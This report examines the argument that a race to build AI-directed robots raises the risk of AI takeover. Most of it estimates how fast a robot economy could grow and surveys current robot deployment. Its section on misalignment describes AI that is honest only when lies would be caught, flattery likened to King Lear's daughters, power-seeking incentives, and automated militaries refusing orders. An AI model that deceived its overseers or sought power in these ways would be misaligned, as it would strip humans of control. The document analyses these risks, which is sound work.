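# Would a race to build AI-directed robots make an AI takeover more likely?

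## The argument and the terms it uses

Several researchers who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) expect future AI systems to run factories, mines and building sites by directing robots. Some of them also expect companies and states to race to achieve this first, and think the race itself would be dangerous. They think people in a hurry would hand physical production to AI systems that nobody had checked properly, and that those systems might then take control of much more than production. In this report, "AI-directed robots" means machines of any shape, such as excavators, drones and welding arms, whose actions a general AI system plans and steers.

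Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Kokotajlo left the AI company OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. He expects AI companies to automate their own research before they automate much else. Their systems would then surpass people at intellectual work while life outside the data centres changed little. Such systems could design almost anything but would have no way to do physical work themselves.

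Kokotajlo said that a company in that position would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make robots, because robots need roughly the same parts and materials as cars. Only some of the output would look human, and the rest would be vehicles, mining and construction machines, and tools for new factories. Robots would be scarce at first, so the company would also hire people with no construction experience, perhaps millions of them. An AI system would watch each worker through a phone and talk them through the job.

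Rodriguez wondered whether anyone would turn the car industry over to robots just because it was physically possible. Kokotajlo gave two reasons to think someone would. If China built a robot industry that could expand itself and the United States did not, the United States would lose wars. Even without a foreign rival, investors who had already made fortunes from the software would gladly pay for the robots. He hopes leaders will make a deal instead, but thinks distrust stands in the way, since each side would suspect the other of hiding a data centre. Rodriguez, summarising the episode, wrote that the first builder would get "unheard-of economic and military advantages", and that Kokotajlo expects the default course from there to end in AI takeover and human extinction.

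Kokotajlo did not number his steps, but they come apart into five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI-directed robots could make physical production grow very fast.
2. Going first would therefore bring a decisive advantage.
3. Rivals who believe this will cut safety.
4. A large robot economy run by AI gives a misaligned AI both the means and a reason to take over.
5. Agreements will not stop the race in time.

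*Conclusion:* the rush to build AI-directed robots raises the chance of an AI takeover.

A *robot economy* is a system of robots, factories, mines and power plants that can make more of itself with little or no human labour. Today a new factory is worth little without people to staff it, but a robot economy would make its own workers, so its growth would not have to wait for the human population to grow. Forecasters describe such growth by its *doubling time*, the time it takes the number of robots, or the size of the economy, to double. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) use the title phrase for growth that keeps accelerating because robot factories build more and better robot factories. They imagine the system reproducing as a whole, with machines making parts for other machines, rather than each robot building a copy of itself.

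An advantage is *decisive* when its holder can impose its will on all rivals, even if they join forces. The *first mover* is whoever reaches a technology before its rivals. A *race* is a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects to lose something important if another side gets there first. *Cutting safety* means skipping, shortening or weakening the work that lowers the risk of harm or loss of control, to save time or money.

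The argument depends heavily on what governments believe. A government that wrongly thought the first mover would dominate the world would hurry just as much as one that was right. Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo how sure he was that leaders would see the race as a matter of national survival. Kokotajlo answered that even if they missed this at first, their own superintelligent advisers would point it out.

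The conclusion also compares the likelihood of takeover with and without a rush, so people with very different overall forecasts can accept it. Kokotajlo gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of a good outcome. Carl Shulman, the source of much of the argument, said in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that takeover was a serious risk but not his median outcome.

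### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, including persuasion and management as well as mathematics. Kokotajlo adds that such a system would learn a new job from as little experience as a person needs, or less, while running faster and more cheaply. Shulman assumes less. In his 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he started from ordinary human abilities, without assuming that software could be hugely better in kind than human minds, and added the advantages software already has. Developers can copy it by the million, run it around the clock and train it on more material than anyone could read in many lifetimes. He thinks that is enough to get a robot industry going, so doubting that minds far beyond ours are possible is not enough to reject the argument.

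A *misaligned* AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. A "goal" here is an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards across many situations, and having one does not require feelings or consciousness. Misalignment can arise because developers train a modern system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. In training, they score the system's behaviour and adjust its internal settings so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common.

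In Shulman's example of how this goes wrong, human raters score an AI's answers and sometimes mark down a true one because it offends their politics or religion, or because they have got a statistical puzzle wrong themselves. A system that is always honest loses points in those cases, but one that is honest only when the raters would catch and punish a lie does not, so training pushes towards the second system. The two systems would behave the same way in nearly every test.

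He compared the danger to the one King Lear faced. Lear gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him, and learned what they were like only after he had given up his power. In the case of robots, developers could in good faith put a misaligned system in charge of factories after watching it behave well for years.

An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain lasting control over the world's important decisions against the will of humans. In the second part of his interview with Patel, Shulman described what this might look like after a robot build-up. A government gives an order to its largely automated military, and the machines do not carry it out. By then the robots are far more powerful than anything people control directly, so nobody can do much about it. Shulman doubted that a takeover would require a formal robot army, since AI would be running the industry anyway.

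An AI takeover is easy to confuse with two other outcomes. The first is a *human coup*, in which the robots obey orders and the danger comes from whoever gives them. Kokotajlo pointed out that even dictators have always needed people to fill their armies and run their factories, whereas a person who controlled the AI systems and their robots would not. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger, because if developers could specify an AI's values exactly, a chief executive might get to choose the values that reshape the world. Kokotajlo called that prospect "terrifying" in its own right. The second outcome is global dominance by one political bloc, which Shulman counts as a separate danger from dominance by rogue AI.

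In a *gradual loss of influence*, nobody seizes power. The introduction to Shulman's 80,000 Hours interview describes how this might begin, with companies run entirely by AI systems working faster and more cheaply than companies that wait for human decisions, and slowly driving them out of business. People could gradually lose their say in the economy without any AI ever disobeying an instruction. The same robots might figure in all three scenarios, but the five premises concern seizure by AI, so a good reason to fear a coup or a gradual loss of influence is not automatically a reason to accept the conclusion.

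### Two kinds of incentive

The word "incentive" turns up on both sides of the argument, and it means something different on each.

On the human side, it refers to the reasons companies and states have to hurry, most obviously profit and fear of rivals. Davidson and Hadshar call the incentives "huge" and list the benefits first, before military technology. Cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, and could give everyone the comfort that only the very rich have now. Greater trust between the great powers would therefore weaken one motive for haste but would not remove the pressure to build.

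On the machine side, it refers to the reasons an AI system might have to seize control. Carlsmith (2021) argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have "instrumental incentives to seek power over humans". An instrumental incentive is a reason to want something as a means to something else. Factories, computers and freedom from interference would help with almost any large goal, so a system could have a use for power even if it didn't value power for its own sake or bear humans any ill will.

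Joe Carlsmith later decided that he had left this idea too vague. In a February 2025 essay, he wrote that an AI won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. Whether it does depends on how its best plan for seizing power compares with its best plan that doesn't involve seizing power, including how likely the seizure is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and whether the AI is disinclined to take the steps along the way. He gives the example of an employee who considers hacking the company's payment system. Money is useful to nearly everybody, but whether a particular employee would steal it depends on the odds of getting caught, how good the job is, and the employee's scruples. An AI can therefore have an incentive to seize power in the weak sense (power would be useful) without having one in the strong sense (seizing it is the best option overall).

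*What power seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, lists the premises of Carlsmith's original argument. One is that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, and a separate one covers the agents' own power-seeking.

Either kind of incentive can exist without the other. A company with no competitors could put a misaligned AI in charge of a robot economy. Two states could also race with well-aligned systems, and one could become dominant without an AI takeover. The five premises link the two incentives. People in a race have less time to discover that a system is misaligned, and they sooner put it in charge of machines it could use to take over.

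Shulman added that a country a year or two ahead of everyone else has time to hold off on building robot armies that might one day turn on it. Once its rivals catch up, it no longer has that time, and he thinks the kind of reasoning that has led to past wars could then persuade leaders to take the risk.

### Where the argument came from

Most of what Kokotajlo described in 2025 had already appeared in Shulman's June 2023 interview with the podcaster Patel. Shulman is an independent researcher who was then advising Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In the first part of the interview, he described converting the car industry to robot production, citing American factories in the Second World War as a precedent, and giving untrained workers smartphones and headsets so that AI could coach them. In the second part, he connected this build-up to takeover, arguing that if the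 major powers cannot give each other credible assurances, each will authorise a robot industry because a power left out of the expansion "would be helpless" against one that had gone through it.

He said in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that, after such an expansion, a war against a country one or two years behind "might be no contest", because the leading country might disable its rival's forces without heavy losses on either side.

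Researchers turned these spoken sketches into estimates and scenarios in 2025. Benjamin Todd worked through the car-factory idea in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*. The estimates were posted on a discussion forum as *Once robots can do physical jobs*, with a note that the post contained nothing too new for people who had followed Shulman for years. In April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told the story as a month-by-month scenario in *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, summarised it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as an arms race that leads both the United States and China to cut corners on safety and automate despite public objections.

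Davidson and Hadshar published their note a month later. A single page of it contains most of the parts of the argument: the large incentives, the competition between states, the possible decisive advantage, and the idea that faster industrial growth could let AI overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to takeover depend on new physical infrastructure. They labelled it a rough research note and said they had less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

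In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson has since discussed with the philosopher Will MacAskill whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. That would be a complication, because the first mover in software and the first mover in robots may then be different countries.

### Forecasts and claims about the present

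Most of the argument is a forecast. No robot economy exists yet, so nobody can measure how fast one would grow, whether its owner could dominate everyone else, or what a misaligned AI would do with it. Todd wrote in 2025 that robots were not "nearly capable enough" for the scale-up he was estimating. The claim that governments will fail to agree in time is also a prediction.

The claim that rivals cut safety is different because it is partly about what companies do now. Kokotajlo said that AI developers already forgo measures that would make their systems harder to steal, such as separating research teams and strictly limiting access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system). He said they have decided that these measures would put them behind their competitors. Shulman made a related claim about states in 2024. He cited American export controls on advanced chips, and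 American and Chinese subsidies for their own chip industries, as signs that an international race had begun before AI had changed any military balance.

The premise about takeover is also partly about current AI systems. Kokotajlo holds that current training often fails to produce the goals that developers write down, and that AI systems already have goals of their own in the limited sense that these are "not the ones we intended". People can test this claim on existing software, without robots.

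Part of the premise about agreements depends heavily on *verification*, the technical methods and inspections that one party can use to check that another is keeping its word. Kokotajlo thinks rivals could relatively easily reach the point of knowing where each other's AI chips are and whether they are switched on. He thinks more research is needed on how to tell what the chips are computing, and how to do so without exposing state secrets.

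## How fast a robot economy could grow

An economy that grows by 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries, doubles in 35 years. Researchers who expect an industrial explosion think a robot economy could double in about one year. Carl Shulman gave the basic reason in his 80,000 Hours interview. When a country's population doubles, its output roughly doubles too, once it has had time to build the extra homes and machines. Doubling computing power hasn't had that effect, because computers could do only a small share of the economy's tasks and the rest didn't keep up. By his estimate, each doubling of computing power has brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expects this to rise towards a full doubling as machines become able to replace people in all kinds of work. Robots that could do any physical job would then raise output as extra people do, and factories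 could make them.

Shulman also thinks a machine economy might copy all its parts every few months, because some complex organisms copy themselves within days. The comparison shows that fast copying is physically possible, but it is weak evidence about machines anyone could build soon. A machine economy would have to start from ore and sunlight, while a rat grows from food that other organisms have already made.

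### The loop and its three stages

In a robot economy, robots build the factories that build more robots. If robots can together do every job in this loop, from digging ore to putting up walls, a workforce twice the size can add twice as many new workers, so growth compounds. A workforce that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the build-up to begin before the loop closes, with AI directing people who do physical work, much like the phone-coached builders in Kokotajlo's account. They think this alone could raise physical output about tenfold. Coaching would bring average workers closer to the best (a factor of about 2), better planning would make ordinary firms as productive as top ones (about 3), and people who had lost office jobs would take up manual work (about 2). Multiplying these factors gives 12, which they round to 10.

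That figure looks high because the multiplication leaves out the machines, steel and power the extra workers would need. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series by Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, compares factories using official US data. A plant near the top of its industry gets roughly 50% more out of the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap. This gain is far smaller than a factor of 3, though part of the difference may be that output per worker varies more than output per unit of all inputs.

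Davidson and Hadshar's second stage is the fully autonomous robot factory. They expect it to arrive gradually, with people keeping the jobs they still do better until none remain. The first robots might specialise in making more robots, because that would pay best. The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of atoms. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface per unit of mass through which to absorb material. Nobody has built such machines that could run an economy, and the estimates of the first doublings don't depend on them.

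### Two quick estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the robot factories would take to double at first, assuming today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to direct it.

One way to estimate how fast a robot economy could grow is to treat American manufacturing as a single large machine that makes machines. In 2022 it used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value. (The source page gives these figures in billions, which cannot be right, because Binder, using accounts from the same government agency, puts all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion.) Dividing the capital by the yearly value added gives 2.1 years for the factories to produce new equipment worth as much as their existing capital. If each new machine went to work as soon as it was finished, the capital would double in about 1.4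 years.

They then lengthen the two-year figure a little, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of new equipment. Replacing it with robots would not be free, but they think running day and night would more than make up for this. Finally, they expect superhuman planning to cut the time by a factor of two to four, which accounts for nearly all of the drop from two years to their final estimate of a year or less. They also treat manufacturing as typical of everything a robot economy would need, although power stations need far more capital relative to their output.

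The other way to estimate growth is to work out how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar call this too simple. The $100,000 includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner can spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population had to double every year, each year's robots would have to pay for a new set of factories, and the factory part of the cost would rise tenfold. With a two-year doubling it would rise fivefold, but in two years the robot would have done $480,000 of work, nearly five times its original price, so earnings and costs would roughly balance. Doubling in five months would mean building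 factories in weeks, at great expense. These corrections move the estimate to between one and two years. If half the cost of a robot is human mental work that AI could do for almost nothing, the estimate falls back to about a year.

They are right to put less weight on this second method, since it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would be unlikely to last once a hundred million robots arrived. They estimate that the first doublings would take "on the order of a few years, rather than months or decades". They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

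### How learning would shorten the doublings

The analysis so far assumes that technology doesn't improve. In most industries, though, costs fall as cumulative production grows. Economists describe this with a *learning curve*, which gives the number of times cumulative production must double before the cost halves. If robots and their factories became half as expensive to make, the same effort would produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double.

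In the studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected, the number is about 3 for the whole economy, between 2 and 10 for energy industries, and 0.2 for computer chips, a well-known exception. The investment firm ARK Invest gives 1 for robots but doesn't publish the data behind that figure. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the three after that take nine months. The robot economy grows about 500-fold in a little over five years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year. The same growth takes seven years if the doubling time halves after every five doublings, and less than two if it halves after every doubling.

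This arithmetic gives absurd results if it is extended far enough. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as had been made by 2025. Extending the steepest learning curve that far gives a doubling time of less than a second. They prefer to base their upper limit on how fast populations of animals with brains can grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A more practical worry, they say, is that one kind of machine with a poor learning curve and no substitute could hold back all the others.

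### Binder's input-output calculation

Davidson and Hadshar's first method treats a whole sector as a single unit. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder instead models 398 industries separately. He uses *input-output tables*, which are government accounts of what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for war.

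The tables show, for example, how much steel, electricity and machining goes into a dollar's worth of cars. Binder adds a second set of accounts for the buildings and equipment each industry needs, and how fast they wear out. He then supposes that the economy puts everything it makes back into production, and looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx$$

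Here $x$ is the list of each industry's yearly output, $Ax$ is what the industries use up in making it, and $Dx$ is what replaces worn-out equipment. $B$ is the equipment each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so $gBx$ is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at rate $g$. Every industry can have a positive output at only one growth rate, called the Von Neumann rate after the mathematician John von Neumann. No economy using these production methods can grow faster than this for long.

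An economy with a single industry illustrates the idea without matrices. Suppose $100 of equipment produces $90 of goods a year. Production uses up $20 of those goods, and repairs take another $10. The remaining $60 can go into expansion, so the economy grows by 60% a year and doubles in about fourteen months.

Binder's result for the real tables happens to be very close to that. If labour is free and factories keep their present hours, he gets 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. He then removes the optimistic assumptions one at a time. The figures below are doubling times for two cases, and he expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between them.

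| What the calculation includes | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing to replace the workers | 0.9 years | 0.55 years |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Delays of six months for buildings, one for equipment | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Roughly half of output going to consumption | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

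The cost of the robots has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000 and thinks it could do about $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in about six weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, robot making accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, while construction's share grows from about 5% to 20% and machinery's from 1% to 17%. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, an economy whose factories kept their present hours would double in 2.1 years. Coarser tables for other rich countries give similar doubling times, from 1.0 years for France to 1.8 for Germany, before any labour costs.

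Binder's estimate of about a year matches Davidson and Hadshar's, but the two are not independent. Both rely on American capital statistics and assume complete automation, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to the first of their two methods. The more detailed calculation also checks that no supplying industry, from copper mining to chemicals, expands too slowly for the result to hold.

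It also describes an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries, whereas the United States makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the change from the current mix to the ideal one while holding living standards at today's level. He measures the economy's size by its energy output, because everything needs energy and power stations take a lot of capital to build. If half of output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to come into use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and again in the next 2.3. The robot population reaches tens of millions within the first few years.

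When Binder let the economy in his model break up existing buildings and machines for reuse, it saved a few months at most. Most existing capital is used to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing. Converted car plants might well supply the first robots quickly, but in his model shortages of power, metals and machine tools still hold back growth for years.

By contrast, Binder argues in the third part of the series that a robot economy would use more labour and lighter equipment than today's factories do, as American industry did in 1947. Modern factories use few workers and durable machines because labour is expensive and capital is cheap, but robots would make labour almost free. A robot economy could also do without offices, canteens and driver's cabs. His central estimate is that such an economy would double in size every four to eight months.

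At that speed, construction delays slow growth much more. In a simple version of Binder's model, an economy that could grow by 200% a year without delays grows by only about 113% if new capital takes six months to come into use. Making its machines twice as productive raises that to about 170%, well short of double. Binder's faster figures also assume that AI removes all the time that permits and other regulation now take, which depends more on governments than on machines.

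A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, because Binder calculates what follows if machines can do all the work and assumes the research needed to reach that point is already done.

### Materials, energy and building time

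An old objection to fast growth is that the Earth is finite. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (technosphere.blog, 2025) argues that people use machines more as they become more efficient, so total energy use still rises, and that faster production uses more material. On this view, physical limits tighten too quickly for AI to cause explosive growth.

Limits of this kind exist, and their importance depends on how far away they are. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that sunlight would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold, and that the planet's built-up area could grow about a hundredfold. Shulman thinks the hardest limit would be waste heat, because an economy that gave off more heat than the Earth can radiate into space would make the planet uninhabitable. But a thousandfold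 increase is about ten doublings, so a limit that high would eventually stop an industrial explosion but wouldn't prevent one. One economy could become hundreds of times larger than its rivals before reaching it.

Some materials could run short much sooner. Copper miners worked ore with about 2% metal in 1900, compared with about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would push them to about 0.15%, close to the point where copper stops forming separate grains and is bound up in ordinary rock. Extracting it from that rock would take 100 to 1,000 times the energy. He treats this as a nuisance because aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the wires have to be thicker. He adds that mining is only about 1% of output, which leaves a lot of room for its costs to rise.

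Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times the size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore calculates the doubling time for an economy that runs entirely on electricity. It rises from 0.9 years to 1.5 with solar panels and batteries, or to 1.4 with nuclear power, before counting building delays or consumption. Fuel scarcity could slow growth by a third or more, one of the larger effects in his work.

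Chip plants and power stations take years to build today. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. If each new building tied up capital for two years before it could be used, the doubling time in Binder's model would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 years. Replying to readers as djbinder, he said he doubted that chip making would be the bottleneck, because it needs only a small share of all physical capital and a growing economy could make up for longer lead times by producing more chips. He accepted that it "could be a strong drag" if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes.

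### Rules, hands and the last few tasks

Governments could forbid much of this. New York and San Francisco make it so hard to build homes that housing there sells for several times what it costs to construct, and Shulman accepts that people who live under such rules will doubt predictions of explosive construction. He answers that other places, such as China and Dubai, let cities be built very quickly, and that the pressure to allow construction rises with the money at stake. Binder similarly argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if one American state bans the robots, another will collect the profits.

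Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as growth of at least 30% a year in world output. As a historical parallel, they cite England's ban on exporting industrial machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which lasted from the 1780s to the 1840s. Smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people anyway, and Parliament eventually gave up. Their conclusion is about whether rules could hold for decades. A five-year delay would hardly affect it, but could decide who leads a race or give developers time to check their systems. The English ban is also an example of a country failing to keep a technology to itself, which is different from a country deciding not to use one.

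Robots may turn out to be bad at manual work. Erdil and Besiroglu count the difficulty of general-purpose robotics among the more compelling reasons to doubt explosive growth, although they still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth. If office work were automated decades before plumbing, the gains would arrive slowly enough to look like ordinary growth. Binder replies that the hardware has been good enough for a long time. People have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. He argues that the machines lacked a mind to control them, and that an AI that could do every remote job would be such a mind.

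His examples show that simple grippers can do skilled work, but not that a $30,000 machine could do it around the clock for years without constant repairs, and his six-week payback depends on that. His claim about control also depends on a strict definition of AI. A system that had mastered every remote job, including real-time control and physical prediction, could presumably drive a robot, but developers might automate nearly all office work well before they had such a system.

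The most general objection is that some jobs will resist automation, and that these will set the pace. Robots can pour concrete a hundred times faster, but the building still waits if only a person can inspect it. Economists call this a bottleneck, and Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for its effect. If a fraction $f$ of tasks still needs people, and machines do the rest in practically unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of

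$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a negative number that measures how poorly one task can stand in for another. The more negative it is, the tighter the bottleneck. With a tenth of tasks left to people and $\rho = -1$, output rises 100-fold. With a quarter of tasks left and $\rho = -2$, it rises only eightfold. Spread over ten years, the first case means growth of 58% a year and the second about 23%, which would be astonishing but below their threshold.

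Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran out, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the remaining one. The formula also gives twentyfold in its harshest case, where no task can substitute for another. The weak part of the answer is its assumption that accountants and shop assistants could quickly become, say, electricians, and that most people can learn the remaining task.

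Distrust of AI systems could also create a bottleneck. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if developers can't get these systems to reliably do what they are told, companies may keep people in charge of important decisions, and growth would have to wait for those people. An alignment problem would not slow growth in this way if the systems appeared trustworthy.

### Why the forecasts are so far apart

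After considering nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models well beyond the conditions in which they have been tested. Their threshold for "explosive" growth is 30% a year, which would double the world economy in 2.6 years. Most of Binder's figures are faster than that.

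Part of Erdil and Besiroglu's case relies on standard growth theory, in which more researchers produce more inventions, which raise output and pay for still more researchers. If AI can do the research, this feedback can make growth keep accelerating. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* disputes that theory. Its author expects growth rates to be orders of magnitude lower, but still expects AI to speed up science a great deal. This criticism doesn't apply to the input-output calculation, which assumes no inventions, or to Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler argument, in which the economy manufactures digital workers with existing technology. They calculate that if an AI worker cost $15,000 to build, saving a fifth of output would be enough to reach 30% growth, though they acknowledge that this calculation leaves out robots.

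*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives a much lower estimate. It compares a world where AI only assists people with one where AI agents can replace workers and multiply, using 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. Growth averaged 2.0% a year with assistive AI and 5.8% with agents. The mean gap was 3.8 percentage points and the median gap was 2.6. By 2045 the economy with agents was about 3.6 times as large on average. At 5.8% a year, it would take twelve years to double, compared with one or two in Binder's work.

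Several assumptions produce the difference, and the cost of AI labour is probably the most important. Binder assumes that one $425,000 server, with its share of the data centre, can do the cognitive work of about 130 workers. Sytsma varies the number of AI workers that a given amount of computing can support by a factor of a thousand across simulations, and this number predicted the growth gap better than anything else. Some of his simulated economies end up with fewer than a tenth as many AI agents as people, so there is little automation to drive growth.

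The estimates also differ because Sytsma averages growth over twenty years starting from today's economy, while Binder starts counting when automation is complete. Fast growth tends to come late in Sytsma's model. In simulations where AI ends up doing at least 90% of research, the economy with agents is growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster by 2045 than the economy without them.

Investment explains some of the remaining difference between Sytsma's and Binder's results. Sytsma's economies save 20–30% of output and spend between 0.3% and 10% of it on computing. Binder's fastest cases reinvest everything, but he finds that energy output would double in under six years even if people consumed 80% of what the economy made. Binder's model can also move resources from services into steel and machinery. Sytsma's model has one kind of output and one kind of ordinary capital, which earns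 a fixed 35% of income, so a rapid increase in AI workers soon leads to a shortage of equipment.

A reader who thinks full automation is likely and cheap therefore has reason to give Binder's argument more weight, while one who doubts it can give the argument less weight without disputing his arithmetic. Many economists' forecasts also depend on what they assume about automation. The best-known low estimate, by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will add about 1% to American output over a decade. Binder objects that this in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Opinion in the profession may be shifting. Techstrong TV's *Economists Warn AI Could Outpace the Industrial Revolution* covers a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including Nobel laureates, calling for immediate government action.

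### What robots would have to do first

The loop needs robots that can do every job between the mine and the finished factory, such as driving excavators, running smelters, wiring buildings, machining parts and assembling other robots. Binder notes that whether machines can also replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters makes no difference to how fast the machine economy can grow. The robots would also have to maintain and repair one another, because they could not work the hours these estimates assume if they had to stop whenever a human technician went home.

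Today's robots are far from this. Binder's examples of what general-purpose systems can do, from August 2026, are folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. He also writes that current AI is not close to doing all the work people do.

The best sign of the loop starting would be the amount of human work still needed for each new robot, both in the factory and in the mines, power stations and building sites that supply it. Even if robots did all the assembly, output could at most double before it ran out of workers if people still did half the work further up the supply chain and nothing could replace them. If people did one task in twenty, the limit would be twentyfold. Binder writes that a few years' delay in putting AI to use is "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AI able to do human work will arrive, which he says might be 2030 or 2050.

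## Whether a robot rush is under way

No country yet has machines that can do every job from mining raw materials to building a finished factory. Governments and companies may still be hurrying to develop them, but the argument holds only if they are hurrying because they fear being beaten. Robot sales can also grow because factories want labour that costs less or is easier to find. Sales figures can't separate these motives, but they do show how large the build-up is and who is building the robots.

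### Who is building the robots

China installs more factory robots than the rest of the world combined. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, Chinese factories added 354,000 in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total. American factories added almost 38,500, about a ninth as many. The United States still became the second-largest market, because Japan's installations fell by 19%. The federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) gives an earlier count of around 2 million robots already at work in Chinese manufacturing, about 4.5 times as many as in Japan.

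This is fast growth for an established industry, but far from a yearly doubling. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 to 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation's forecasts imply that annual installations will rise by about 7% a year between 2026 and 2029. Trade also remains open. Foreign companies supplied 159,000 of the robots that China installed in 2025. Their installations there grew by 27%, compared with 15% for Chinese makers, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

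The humanoid robot business is much smaller but is growing much faster. Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts: 19,100 worldwide from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 by Chinese makers alone from a Chinese industry alliance. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports a still higher figure, more than 40,000, from the head of a national industry body in China. There is less dispute about the Chinese share of shipments, which both that official and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) put at about 97%.

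Even the lowest count of humanoid shipments is 272% higher than a year before, according to China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026). At that pace shipments double about every six months, as fast as the fastest case in Binder's table. But the similarity is superficial, because Binder's figures are for a whole economy. Humanoid shipments started from only about 5,000 in half a year, and sales of new products often grow this fast at first. The highest count implies about 80,000 humanoids a year, far below the roughly 600,000 industrial robots that factories now install annually.

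Chinese officials are pushing hard for more AI-directed robots, or "embodied AI", a term with roughly the same meaning. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, traces how the technology moved up the government's agenda. China's premier listed it among the industries of the future in March 2025, and the Communist Party's Central Committee later recommended it as a source of growth for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030). In June 2026 several ministries started a programme to train humanoid robots in real workplaces.

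Much of the money comes from local governments. The city of Beijing has set up a 15-year fund of 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) for AI and robotics, or roughly $1 billion a year. Shanghai's fund for embodied AI began with about $77 million. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer compare this with China's electric car industry, where provinces competing to build up their own companies wasted enormous sums and built far too many factories, but also produced world-leading companies. Some of the rush in China therefore comes from competition between provinces, and would continue even if the United States had no robots.

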